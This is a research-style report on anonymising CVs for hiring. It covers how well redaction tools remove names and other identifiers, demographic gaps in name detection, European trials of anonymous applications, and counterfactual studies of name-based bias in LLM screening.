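Researchers usually evaluate redaction software by its recall, the share of identifying details it removed, and its precision, the share of its removals that were identifying. If a CV contains ten identifying details and the software masks twelve passages, nine of them correctly, its recall is 90% and its precision 75%. Low recall leaves the candidate exposed, while low precision means the software deletes harmless text that the evaluator may need. Both figures are usually calculated by comparing the software's removals with human annotations. This comparison is imperfect because there is often more than one acceptable way to anonymise a text, as Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues point out in *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024).

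The best results on CVs come from an easy test. Yashwant and colleagues generated 100 CVs for warehouse jobs, each containing nine personal details. Patterns and the known-entity rule caught 88.9% of the details but missed all 100 referees' names. Three designs that added NER caught every detail and kept every skill, employer and city on the list of terms to preserve. The fastest took about 13 milliseconds per CV, compared with nine seconds for a typical LLM call, so saving time is a poor reason to rely on patterns alone. The CVs averaged only 523 characters, shared one layout and used only five different referees' names. Yashwant and colleagues expect all the designs to miss some details in real documents.

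Tests on messier text give much worse figures. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested nine tools on 16,000 notes, made by inserting names into 100 templates based on real hospital discharge notes. One model from spaCy, the software library that Yashwant and colleagues also used, had 92% precision but only 63% recall. The best tool, flair, had 92% precision and 97% recall. Microsoft's commercial service had 96% recall, but a third of what it flagged as names was something else.

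One missed mention is enough to reveal a name, so the share of CVs that still contain a name can be higher than the share of mentions missed. If each CV mentions names three times and the software catches 97.4% of mentions, as flair did, about 8% of CVs will keep at least one name, assuming the misses are independent. For this reason, *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) recommends calculating recall per person or thing rather than per mention.

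Walia and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of documents in which any name survived. On 1,067 real police reports, this was 71.3% for Presidio and 66.6% for Privacy Filter, a redaction tool that OpenAI released in April 2026. A hiring pipeline should do better because most CVs are shorter than these reports and name fewer people, but the reports are a fairer test of ordinary writing than generated CVs.

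LLMs did much better, though the instructions seem to have mattered more than the model. GABRIEL, another OpenAI tool, left a name in 22.8% of reports when it ran on GPT-5.4. Walia and colleagues' bc2, which runs on the older GPT-4.1, left one in 2.1%. Its first version failed on 11.1%, and they then checked the output and rewrote the instructions to cover what it had missed. They refined and scored the tool on the same reports, so the 2.1% is probably somewhat too low.

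Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested in *RAT-Bench* whether people could still be identified from redacted text. They generated medical, meeting and chatbot transcripts about invented people with realistic combinations of characteristics, redacted the transcripts, and had an LLM guess the missing details. They counted a person as identified if the LLM recovered a direct identifier such as a phone number, or enough other details to narrow the US population to fewer than five people.

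After Presidio's redaction, the LLM identified 41% of people when identifiers were in their standard form and 77% when the transcripts used slang or unusual formatting. After GPT-4.1's redaction, the rates were 26% and 58%. They were lowest after redaction by Microsoft's Azure service, at 22% and 33%, but Azure often removed harmless words too.

Presidio's results also vary by language. On a smaller set of profiles in standard form, the rate after Presidio's redaction was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while the rate after GPT-4.1's redaction stayed at about 25% in all three. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) extends the benchmark to Malaysian identifiers and English text, where Presidio left 45% of people identifiable and the best LLM set-up left 23%.

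Even software with perfect recall would remove only the details on its list. Krčo and colleagues also tried a method in which one LLM repeatedly redacts the text while another tries to guess the missing details. It left 2% of people identifiable in the standard texts when given the exact attributes to hide, and 56% when given Presidio's general-purpose list instead.

Walia and colleagues found the same weakness in California's law, which requires prosecutors' offices to remove names, explicit mentions of race and descriptions of skin colour. They estimated how often a statistical model could identify the White person in a pair of arrested people from the same county, only one of them White. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 82% of the time using the clues in the full reports, 70% using only those that the law leaves in, and 63% when locations, hair colour and eye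 colour were also removed.

### Whose names and skills go missing

Software recognises some groups' names less reliably than others'. *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2020) reports that NER models recognised White-associated first names more reliably than others, and attributes part of the gap to training data with more White names. In *Behind the Mask* (2022), Mansfield, Paullada and Howell tested masking tools from Amazon, Google and Microsoft by inserting several thousand names into 32 sentences from customer-service chats. The table shows how often each tool missed a name. The first two rows compare first names that are about equally common in the United States.

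| Names | Amazon | Google | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First names, Asian and Pacific Islander | 38.2% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| First names, White | 25.3% | 18.6% | 25.8% |
| Full names in Congress, Asian and Pacific Islander | 23.0% | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Full names in Congress, White or other | 12.1% | 6.7% | 7.7% |

Software recognises full names more easily, which helps with CVs, but the gap between groups remains. The Congress comparison includes only 16 Asian and Pacific Islander members, and Presidio's gaps in the table were not statistically significant. The group whose names are missed most often also varies. In a separate comparison of equally common names, Amazon's tool missed Hispanic names most often and Black names least, while Presidio missed Black names most. On a list of New York babies' names, Google's tool missed 62.8% of Black girls' names and 25.2% of White boys' names.

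Part of the explanation is that some names are short or have other meanings. Mansfield and colleagues found that the tools missed 42% of first names that are also ordinary words, compared with 24% of other first names. In Xiao and colleagues' test, the two hardest names to detect both began with "An", and "Cleveland" was also among the hardest. But when Xiao and colleagues tested only names with a second meaning, most of the racial gaps remained. On average, the tools also recognised rare White names better than more common Asian ones.

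A low overall error rate can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and the software leaves the name in 2% of CVs, which is 20 people. If the errors fall evenly, they affect 18 majority candidates and two minority candidates. If all 20 are minority candidates, the software has left the name in a fifth of that group's CVs and in none of the majority's, yet its developer can truthfully advertise a 98% success rate.

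Suppose the evaluator shortlists 30% of nameless CVs from either group but only 15% of those with a visible minority name. If the misses are spread evenly, the minority group can expect 29.7 places instead of 30. If they are all in the minority group, it can expect 24 places from the 80 nameless CVs and three from the other 20, or 27 in all. The impact ratio is then 27% ÷ 30% = 0.9, which is above the four-fifths benchmark, so an audit of selection rates would not flag the problem even though 20 people had their chances halved. The evaluator could cause this gap without knowing which group a name belongs to, because only minority candidates in this pool have names left on their CVs.

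Real gaps are smaller than in this example. At Google's rates for the full names in the table, the software would miss the names of about 60 of the 900 majority candidates and 12 of the 100 minority candidates. An employer can measure the gap in its own software by testing it on invented CVs with names from each group and reporting the misses by group instead of as one average.

Better training data can close much of the gap in recall between common and rare names. When Xiao and colleagues retrained the spaCy model on clinical notes containing names from many groups, its recall rose from 62% to 95% and the gap shrank to a fifth of its original size. Retraining on the same kind of notes with only popular names made the gap five times its original size, but a vendor that reported only average recall would have counted this as an improvement too, because recall rose to 74%.

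There is less evidence on whether parsers overlook some groups' skills. The project *Bias Analysis in CV Parsing Pipeline* compares a commercial parser's output with the original text of anonymised Italian CVs. According to its *Pipeline* page, the team wrote regexes to find driving licences and language skills, and matched job titles against the EU's official list of occupations, first by exact wording and then by meaning. They counted a candidate as a miss if the CV clearly mentioned a skill that the parser failed to record. The team found numerous discrepancies and then compared the errors by gender, location and CV length.

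That comparison needs to include CV length because differences in length can look like bias. If a parser misses more in long CVs, and one sex tends to write longer ones, a gap between men and women will appear even if the parser treats CVs of the same length alike. The check also probably understates the problem, because its regexes recognise only conventional wording and it excluded corrupted, very short and badly translated CVs, which parsers are most likely to misread. Layout can cause misses too, and in an extraction pipeline later stages can't correct them because they don't have the original CV.

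### Identifiers outside the name field

Redaction software misses some identifiers because they are outside the CV's text. The UNU prototype matches each CV with the candidate's written answers by file name, and its documentation suggests using file names that include the candidate's name. Word and PDF files also often store the author's name in their properties. A developer can avoid both problems by giving the evaluator plain text labelled with a random code.

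Links are harder to redact. A LinkedIn address usually contains the person's name, and Yashwant and colleagues' pattern catches it, but the pattern covers only LinkedIn and GitHub, so it would miss a personal website or online portfolio. UNU's software removes email addresses, phone numbers and profile links before parsing, but only if the CV is going to an AI provider without an approved data-handling agreement. This protects the candidate's privacy but doesn't hide her identity from an evaluator running on an approved provider.

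Software needs to redact referees' names, which can point to a particular workplace or community, and gendered words in their comments. The comments often contain "he" or "she", which NER models don't label because pronouns aren't names. In English, software can replace most pronouns with "they", but terms like "mother of two" and "chairwoman" need their own rules. German is harder because most job titles have a masculine and a feminine form, so the German test in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) includes a separate step that makes the wording gender-neutral.

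## What did anonymous applications do when people made the decisions?

European employers tested anonymous applications with human recruiters long before LLMs were used to score CVs. When recruiters couldn't see who the applicants were, those from immigrant backgrounds got more interviews in Gothenburg and Helsinki but fewer in France. Recruiters learned who the candidates were at the interview, so the trials also give some evidence on whether an early gain or loss lasted until the job offer.

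### What recruiters received

Most of the trials hid much more than the name. In Gothenburg, where two city districts took part from October 2004 to June 2006, applicants extracted the information themselves by filling in a separate form about their education and work experience. The instructions told them not to reveal their sex, their ethnicity or which school they had attended. *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?* (Åslund and Nordström Skans, 2007) reports that about 11% of the forms named the place of education anyway. When applicants sent only an ordinary application, personnel staff covered the identifying details with correction fluid or filled in the form themselves.

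In Helsinki's pilot, from February to December 2020, HR staff summarised applications by hand for hiring managers. According to *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola, 2023), the summaries included work experience, education, degree titles and the motivation letter. They left out the name, address, age, language skills and school, and gave the length of past jobs without the dates. The pilot covered 99 openings, but the researchers could confirm anonymity for only 44. They think this was partly because HR lacked the staff to do the extra work.

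Eight German organisations tried four ways of anonymising applications in a trial that began in November 2010. Some used a standard application form, some switched off fields in their online form, one copied the permitted details into a new document, and others blacked out details in the originals. *Anonymous job applications in Europe* (Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann, 2012) reports that blacking out was slow and error-prone, while a standard form worked well once an employer had designed it. Recruiters especially welcomed the removal of the photograph that German applicants usually attach, because it often gave them a misleading first impression.

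### Who got interviews

Åslund and Nordström Skans compared 62 openings in two Gothenburg districts that used anonymous applications (1,408 applicants) with 47 openings in a third district that used ordinary ones (2,121 applicants). Most of the jobs were in childcare, schools, social services and health care. About a fifth of all applicants got an interview. In the district with ordinary applications, women were 6 percentage points less likely to get one than similarly qualified men, and people of non-Western origin were 9 points less likely than similar applicants of Swedish origin. In the anonymous districts, neither gap differed significantly from zero. Anonymity therefore seems to have raised both groups' chances of an interview by about 8 points.

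The city didn't choose the districts at random. The personnel office in the comparison district was sceptical of the method because it saw anonymity as an obstacle to its own work on ethnic diversity. Yet the gap for non-Western applicants appeared in that district. Individual managers chose the interviewees, and the personnel office's commitment to diversity evidently didn't determine their choices.

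Helsinki anonymised applications for 13 job titles, including administrative assistants, youth workers and planners. Kanninen and colleagues measured how interview rates changed for these jobs and subtracted the change for the city's other jobs over the same period. Before the pilot, 4.0% of applicants with foreign-sounding first names got an interview, against 8.3% of those with Finnish-sounding names. The pilot raised the foreign-named group's chances by 4.9 percentage points relative to the Finnish-named group, enough to close the gap, though the estimate is only weakly significant. The researchers found no clear effect on women, who already did better than men.

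The French trial had the strongest design, because it randomly assigned which employers received anonymous CVs. France passed a law requiring anonymous CVs in 2006 but never enforced it, and in 2009 the government launched a voluntary programme instead. The public employment service, Pôle Emploi, invited firms with more than 50 employees to take part if they had asked it to pre-select applicants. Its staff picked suitable candidates for each vacancy, then sent the firm, at random, either their usual CVs or versions without the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children.

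J-PAL's summary, *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, gives results for 1,268 applicants. With ordinary CVs, minority candidates (migrants and residents of deprived neighbourhoods) were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview. With anonymous CVs, they were 13 percentage points less likely. *Anonymous CVs don't work*, a newspaper report in The Connexion, says that with anonymous CVs, minority candidates' chances fell from one in ten to one in 22, while everyone else's rose from one in eight to one in six. Women did better with anonymous CVs when competing with men, but in about half of the vacancies all the candidates were of the same sex.

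Announcing that a job uses anonymous applications can also change who applies. Helsinki's anonymous openings attracted about six more applicants each than expected, and the share of women rose by about 6 percentage points. The share of applicants with foreign-sounding names, the group the city most wanted to help, fell by about 3 points, although that could be chance. In Gothenburg, the anonymous openings drew half as many applicants as the ordinary ones, perhaps because the extra form put people off. Dislike of anonymity is a less likely reason, because potential applicants in *More Than Bias Reduction?* (2026) preferred anonymised CVs to standard forms and liked traditional CVs least.

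### When the recruiter was helping

Krause and colleagues explain the conflicting results by how recruiters treated a group before applications were anonymised. If recruiters discriminated against the group, anonymising raises its chances. If they treated everyone alike, anonymising changes nothing. If they favoured the group, to make up for past under-representation or because they wanted a more varied workforce, anonymising lowers its chances.

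In a randomised trial at a European economic research institute, summarised by Krause and colleagues, women applying for post-doctoral jobs were more likely than men to get an interview when recruiters could see applicants' names, and this advantage disappeared when the names were hidden. *Going blind to see more clearly* (2017), by the Australian government's behavioural economics team, reported the same pattern in a shortlisting exercise with public servants. The assessors favoured women and minority candidates when they could see the names, so hiding the names reduced those candidates' chances.

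Anonymity prevents employers from favouring candidates of an under-represented sex or ethnicity. Whether this is a loss depends on what the employer wants and what the law allows. Swedish law, for instance, let employers prefer the under-represented sex when two candidates had equal credentials, but didn't let them do the same for ethnicity.

In France, firms chose whether to take part in the trial, and 62% of those that Pôle Emploi approached agreed. J-PAL reports that these firms interviewed and hired more minority candidates from ordinary CVs than the firms that refused. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, who ran the trial, give this self-selection as one reason for their result in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015). The employers most likely to discriminate had largely stayed out, so anonymity mostly constrained employers who were already treating minority candidates fairly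 or favourably.

Because firms chose whether to take part, researchers have suggested that a compulsory scheme might have worked better, but it would have needed a very large effect on the firms that refused. At the volunteer firms, anonymity widened the interview gap between minority and other candidates by 10.7 percentage points. If the other 38% of firms had similar numbers of applicants, their gap would have had to narrow by about 17 points to cancel that out. But at the volunteer firms, only about one in eight non-minority candidates got an interview from an ordinary CV, and the gap can't be larger than that rate. Self-selection explains why the French result was so bad, but unless the firms that refused interviewed far more freely, a compulsory scheme probably wouldn't have produced a gain. The French government gave up the policy in 2015.

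During Helsinki's pilot of anonymous hiring, the city chose the job titles and managers had no say. From early 2021 managers could decide for themselves, and they used anonymous hiring for fewer than 2% of openings. Those who chose it were more often men, younger and native speakers of Finnish. Kanninen and colleagues had no measure of how biased individual managers were, so they couldn't tell whether the scheme was now reaching those who most needed it.

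In the German trial, one employer's results depended on which ordinary applications the anonymous ones were compared with. The employer reviewed 809 anonymous applications, mostly from people aged about 20. In a comparison with the previous year's ordinary applications, anonymity raised the interview chances of applicants with a migrant background by 30 points and made no difference to women. In a comparison with ordinary applications reviewed earlier in the same year, it lowered women's chances by 14 points and had no detectable effect on migrants. Only about 3% of the 809 applicants, roughly 24 people, had a migrant background, so a few decisions could have produced the 30-point gain. Krause and colleagues treat their results only as indications, because the organisations volunteered, most had already taken steps to promote minority groups, and the data on ordinary applications were poor.

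### Losing the explanation for a weak record

Anonymity can remove allowances for a candidate's circumstances as well as favouritism. J-PAL reports that the French volunteer firms gave less weight to interrupted work histories and other negative signs when the candidate came from a minority. In 2009, unemployment in France was 15% among immigrants and 8% among everyone else, so a spell without work was weaker evidence about an immigrant's ability. Recruiters could allow for that if they knew the candidate's background, but had no reason to when the CV was anonymous.

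An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that half of the applicants in every area would do the job well. In areas with plenty of work, 10% of these good applicants have a long gap on their CV, compared with 30% of the others. In areas with high unemployment, the figures are 30% and 50%, because good workers lose their jobs there too. If a recruiter knows where candidates live, someone with a gap has an estimated 25% chance of being good if they come from an area with plenty of work, and 37.5% if they come from one with high unemployment. If the recruiter doesn't know, and a fifth of applicants come from high-unemployment areas, the best estimate for anyone with a gap is 29%. This lowers the estimate for candidates with gaps from high-unemployment areas by more than 8 points and raises it for the others by about 4.

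The recruiter in this example judges people more accurately by using a detail that is often a proxy for ethnicity, so accuracy conflicts with equal treatment. Anonymising applications gives priority to treating identical CVs identically.

Hiding employment gaps as well as names avoids part of the problem. In the Helsinki trial, managers saw how long each past job had lasted but not when, so they couldn't spot a break between jobs. The French trial removed candidates' ages from CVs, but employers could still see interruptions in their work history. This may be one reason the two trials had different results, though the cities, jobs and employers also differed in many other ways.

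Removing more information can also hurt some applicants. In Gothenburg, hiding foreign origin required hiding the place of education, but Åslund and Nordström Skans point out that an immigrant with a degree from a prestigious university and an international career will probably look worse to many employers without those details. They also found that having the exact qualification in the job advert mattered more when applications were anonymous. Recruiters seem to rely more on formal requirements when they can't see the application letter and other softer evidence, which helps candidates with conventional records.

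### After the interview

Candidates who get an interview can still be rejected there, so opponents of anonymous applications argue that anonymity only postpones discrimination until employers meet the candidate. Krause and colleagues reply that much discrimination is unconscious, that it is strongest when employers choose whom to interview, and that meeting someone from a group tends to weaken stereotypes about it. The table shows the effect of anonymity on each group's chances compared with the other applicants.

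| Trial and group | Interviews | Job offers or hires |
|---|---|---|
| Gothenburg, non-Western origin | Up about 8 points | No change |
| Gothenburg, women | Up about 8 points | Up about 7 points |
| Helsinki, foreign-sounding first names | Up about 5 points | Up about 7 points |
| Helsinki, women | No clear change | No clear change |
| France, minority candidates | Down about 11 points | Down about 4 points |
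| Dutch city, non-Western names | Gap disappeared | No gap with either type of application |

The Gothenburg study had too few job offers to establish a reversal at interview, although the top row looks like one and people often cite it that way. About a quarter of the applicants who got an interview received an offer. At that rate, an 8-point rise in interviews for non-Western applicants would have led to a rise of about 2 points in offers. With only 167 offers in the whole study, the margin of error on the estimated change in offers was about 4 points either way, too wide to detect such a rise. The interviewers may have turned these candidates down because of their origin, but the figures are also consistent with equal treatment.

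By the same arithmetic, the extra interviews that women in Gothenburg got should have raised their offer rate by about 2 points, but the estimated increase is nearly 7. Managers knew which candidates were women when they made offers, so hiding applicants' sex at the first stage can't directly account for the rest. Managers in the anonymous districts may have been more willing to hire women than those in the comparison district, which would also cast some doubt on the interview result.

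Helsinki's hiring figure needs similar caution. The 7-point gain in hires is larger than the 5-point gain in interviews that should have produced it. Before the pilot, 930 people applied for jobs with the titles it later covered. About one in nine had a foreign-sounding first name, and the city hired 0.7% of that group, or roughly one person. Records of who got the job were also missing much more often for the pilot's openings than for others. When Kanninen and colleagues identified foreign background by first language, surname or full name instead, the gain in hiring was between 3 and 5 points. There was a gain on every measure, so some of it probably lasted past the interview, but how much is uncertain.

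There was no sign in payroll records that anonymity led Helsinki to hire worse people. Over about their first year, recruits from the pilot's job titles earned around €220 (1%) more than expected and stayed almost exactly as long as expected. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference in either direction.

The Dutch trials, run in the administration of one large city in 2006 and 2007, produced different results again. People with non-Western names got fewer interviews with ordinary applications, but there was no gap in job offers with either ordinary or anonymous ones. If that is right, discrimination at the first stage reduced those candidates' interviews more than their job offers, and anonymity could do little to increase the offers.

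### What carries over to software

The interview evidence applies almost unchanged to automated screening, because even when software chooses the shortlist, a person usually still meets the candidates and learns what the redaction hid.

The starting point matters for models too. If a model marks a group down, removing names can help that group, but if the model favours the group, removing them will hurt it. An employer can find out which is happening by scoring counterfactual pairs, which is much easier with software than with staff. One of the German organisations asked a separate team to review blacked-out copies of applications that it had already assessed, but the recruiters knew the exercise was fictitious and may have behaved differently. A model can score the same CV with and without the name in separate calls, so that the first score doesn't affect the second.

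Software can also remove context, and how much depends on the redaction method. For An Pham, the invented data analyst, the worst tool would delete the mention of her daughter as personal information but leave the dates that show her career break. The evaluator would then see the gap without the explanation, as many French employers did. An employer can tell a model to ignore career breaks, which makes the same allowance for all candidates, including those whose CVs don't explain the break.

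Trials with human reviewers tell us least about automated hiring when it comes to the clues that remain after anonymisation. When Åslund and Nordström Skans dropped the Gothenburg applications in which identifying information had leaked, the results stayed much the same. That is reassuring about busy managers, who may not notice a school's name or know what it implies. It is little evidence about a model, which processes every word of every CV and can combine clues that a person would miss, such as a turn of phrase in a motivation letter and a volunteering role. The trials therefore can't establish whether the same redaction would hide as much from software, or whether a model would act on what it picks up.

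Automated hiring also differs in scale. In Gothenburg and Helsinki, dozens or hundreds of managers made the choices, each with their own habits, and a candidate overlooked by one could apply to another. If many employers use the same model, she will face the same preference at each of them. None of these trials measured how that affects a person's chances of finding work.

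## How much does removing the name change an AI model's decisions?

Removing the name from a CV can remove only the effect the name had on the model's decision. Researchers measure this effect with counterfactual pairs, which are CVs that differ only in the name. With recent models, the average gap is usually small and favours women and Black candidates more often than men and White ones. The gap also depends on whether the model scores each CV alone, chooses between two, or estimates a salary.

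### Embedding models in 2024

An early test, Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), found strong effects. It covered three embedding models, which rank CVs by how closely they resemble a job description. All three build on Mistral-7B, a language model from 2023. Wilson and Caliskan used 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and put different first names at the top of the CVs, always with the surname Williams. They then checked whether the CVs closest to each job description came equally from every race and gender group.

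White-associated names did better in 85.1% of the statistical tests, and female-associated names did better in only 11.1%. Black men did worst, and other groups did better than them in up to 100% of tests. These percentages are shares of tests, so they don't measure how many applicants were affected.

Part of the racial gap may come from how common the names are. To mirror the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appear about 5.5 times as often in a large text collection as the Black men's names. When they matched the names for frequency in a different way, Black names could come out ahead in most tests. A model that marks down rare names would probably also mark down a White candidate with an unusual one. Removing the name removes the effect in either case.

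Shortening the CVs also raised the number of biased outcomes by up to 22.2%, because the name then made up more of the text. A pipeline that cuts a CV down to a few fields but keeps the name could therefore increase the name's influence.

### Fourteen chat models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States, the researchers invented four pairs of candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. For thirteen of the models, a similar test compared male and female names.

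The table shows six of the models. Positive gaps favour White or male names, and an asterisk marks a gap that could easily be due to chance. The last column shows how often the two candidates in a Black–White pair got different answers.

| Model | Released | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
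| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White names and the only one that favoured men. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, although two of those gaps disappear after a correction for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear racial gap. Ten of the twelve later models in the sex test favoured women.

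Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is larger than the 1.6 percentage points that a field experiment found among 108 large American employers. That comparison makes the model look worse than it was, because it advanced 91% of candidates. In the 2004 field experiment that made this method famous, White names got 50% more callbacks than Black names, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo's impact ratio between the two groups is about 0.98.

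The study's largest gap, 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku, is more serious because the model advanced only about a quarter of candidates, roughly 22% of men and 28% of women. The men's impact ratio is 0.79, just below the four-fifths benchmark, and the name is the only possible cause of the gap apart from chance. No other model came close to falling below that benchmark.

The average gap can be small even when a model often treats paired candidates differently, if the differences favour each group about equally often. Nghiem and colleagues found this pattern with CV summaries. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two candidates in 1,775 pairs, favouring the White name in 871 and the Black name in 904. Some of these differences may be random, since the study didn't submit the same CV twice under one name to measure how often the answer changes anyway. Other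 conditions can also matter far more than names. GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the sex test, although the prompt was the same.

### Did the bias really reverse?

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models and suggest that later rounds of training caused it, but they didn't test this. Their older generation includes only one model, and other researchers who tested GPT-3.5 got different results.

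An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented CVs for entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. They drew the work experience, education and skills at random and added names that signalled sex and race. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. The model favoured women, whereas in Gao and colleagues' test it favoured men. The racial results also differ from that test, because only Black men scored below White men. An audit that ignored sex would have found a gap of 0.07 points between Black and White candidates.

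These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but a cut-off magnifies them. An and colleagues estimated the effect of advancing every candidate who scored at least 80, about 35% of the total. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to advance than White men, White women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the team's summary of its later work, adds GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. All five models favoured women, and most gave Black men lower scores.

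*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) covers eight models available in 2023, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Mistral 7B. In general, these models rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones, which also complicates the idea that an earlier preference for White names has reversed. It is safer to say that models since 2024 rarely favour White names in this kind of test than to say that all earlier models favoured them.

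Names are a weaker signal of race than of sex, which may help explain why the racial results vary more. Keita and colleagues showed four models only a title and a name and asked them to guess the candidate's background. The models identified the sex correctly in 99.9% of answers and Arab names in 93.5%, but Black names in only 45.8%.

### Scoring one CV or choosing between two

In most of these tests, the model assessed one candidate at a time. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) instead made 22 models, most of them from 2024 or early 2025, choose between two CVs for the same job, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Rozado gave each pair to the model twice, swapping the names the second time, so differences between the CVs could not favour either sex.

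The 22 models chose the woman over the man 56.9% of the time. Every model favoured women, and women led in all 70 professions, though the lead for carpenters could be chance. Adding a line stating the candidate's sex raised the women's share to 58.9%. But when the same models scored the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women's average lead was negligible, and no model showed a significant gap.

If two CVs are about equally good, a slight preference for one name can settle a forced choice, but it often won't be enough to move a whole-number score from 8 to 9. Removing names therefore matters most when the model compares candidates directly, particularly finalists with similar qualifications. Small gaps can still appear when models score CVs separately. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), Japanese CVs with women's names scored an average of 0.16 points higher than those with men's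 names across five models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the largest gaps, and the gap for Llama 3.3 70B was not significant.

The order of the CVs had a larger effect than the names. The models Rozado tested chose the first CV in the prompt 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 favoured it significantly. Redaction can't fix this, so employers that use a model to compare candidates also need to shuffle the CVs and repeat the comparison.

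The same model can favour different groups in different comparisons. Rozado found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured women, but it placed men well ahead in the ranking test in *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025). *FAIRE* compared CVs from different people and didn't swap the names on each pair, so the quality or order of the CVs may explain some of the difference.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main comparisons before collecting data, then changed only the names in job, loan and medical triage cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant gap after correction for multiple testing, according to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). Switching between rating and ranking changed the results about as much as changing the names did. Their yes-or-no hiring test could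 detect a gap of about half a percentage point, so it would probably have detected gaps the size of the larger ones in Gao and colleagues' study.

A gap in one job may not show up in an average across jobs. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), the model Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's CV a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. Testing many combinations of model, job and group will produce some large gaps by chance, so an employer that finds one should repeat the test before drawing conclusions.

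### Named and nameless CVs

Removing the name from a CV can change its score, an effect that tests swapping one name for another don't measure. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares named CVs with nameless copies. Adding a name raised the score in some models and lowered it in others. One Claude model scored a strong finance CV higher with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with none. A Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant's CV for a fraud-related job lower with any of those names than with none.

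Wen and colleagues' results show a similar effect. Llama 3.3 70B gave the original CVs an average score of 4.76. After the researchers added details that signalled race, such as names or activities, scores fell by 0.36 points for Asian candidates and 0.35 for Black candidates. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model was biased against these groups, but White candidates' scores also fell, by 0.30, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups was only 0.10.

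An employer that starts redacting names should therefore recheck its cut-off score, because the same cut-off may now let through more or fewer people. It also needs to redact consistently, because having any name on the CV could help or hurt the few candidates whose names the software misses.

### The header and the descriptions

A CV can signal sex without a name, and Keita and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much bias remains as a result. They used five models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B). Besides the written rationales, they asked each model to estimate a salary for the male and female versions of every CV. The two versions differed only in the header (name, title and pronouns) and the planted descriptions.

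The models read each CV in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior HR expert with training in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male version than for the female version, by $756 to $2,715 (1.0% to 2.8%). Most of the recent callback tests had the opposite result. But a salary estimate is a different decision from a callback, and the male and female versions differed in more than the name.

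To separate the two causes, the researchers made versions of 300 of the CVs with every combination of male and female headers and descriptions. GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so they used the other four models. The table shows how much the male header and the male descriptions each raised the salary estimate, as a percentage of the average for the original female version. An asterisk marks an effect that could easily be due to chance.

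| Model and role | Male header | Male descriptions | Both together | Header's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% | 59% |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% | 36% |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41%* | +1.03% | +0.62% | |
| Llama, senior expert | +1.99% | +1.68% | +3.67% | 54% |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | +0.45%* | +1.51% | +1.96% | |
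| Mistral, senior expert | +0.47%* | +2.85% | +3.32% | |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | −0.19%* | +1.49% | +1.29% | |

The header had a detectable effect in four of the eight cases, where it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Redacting the whole header, including the title and pronouns, would have left the rest of the gap. In the other four cases, the header's effect was too small to distinguish from chance, so redacting it might have made no measurable difference. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases.

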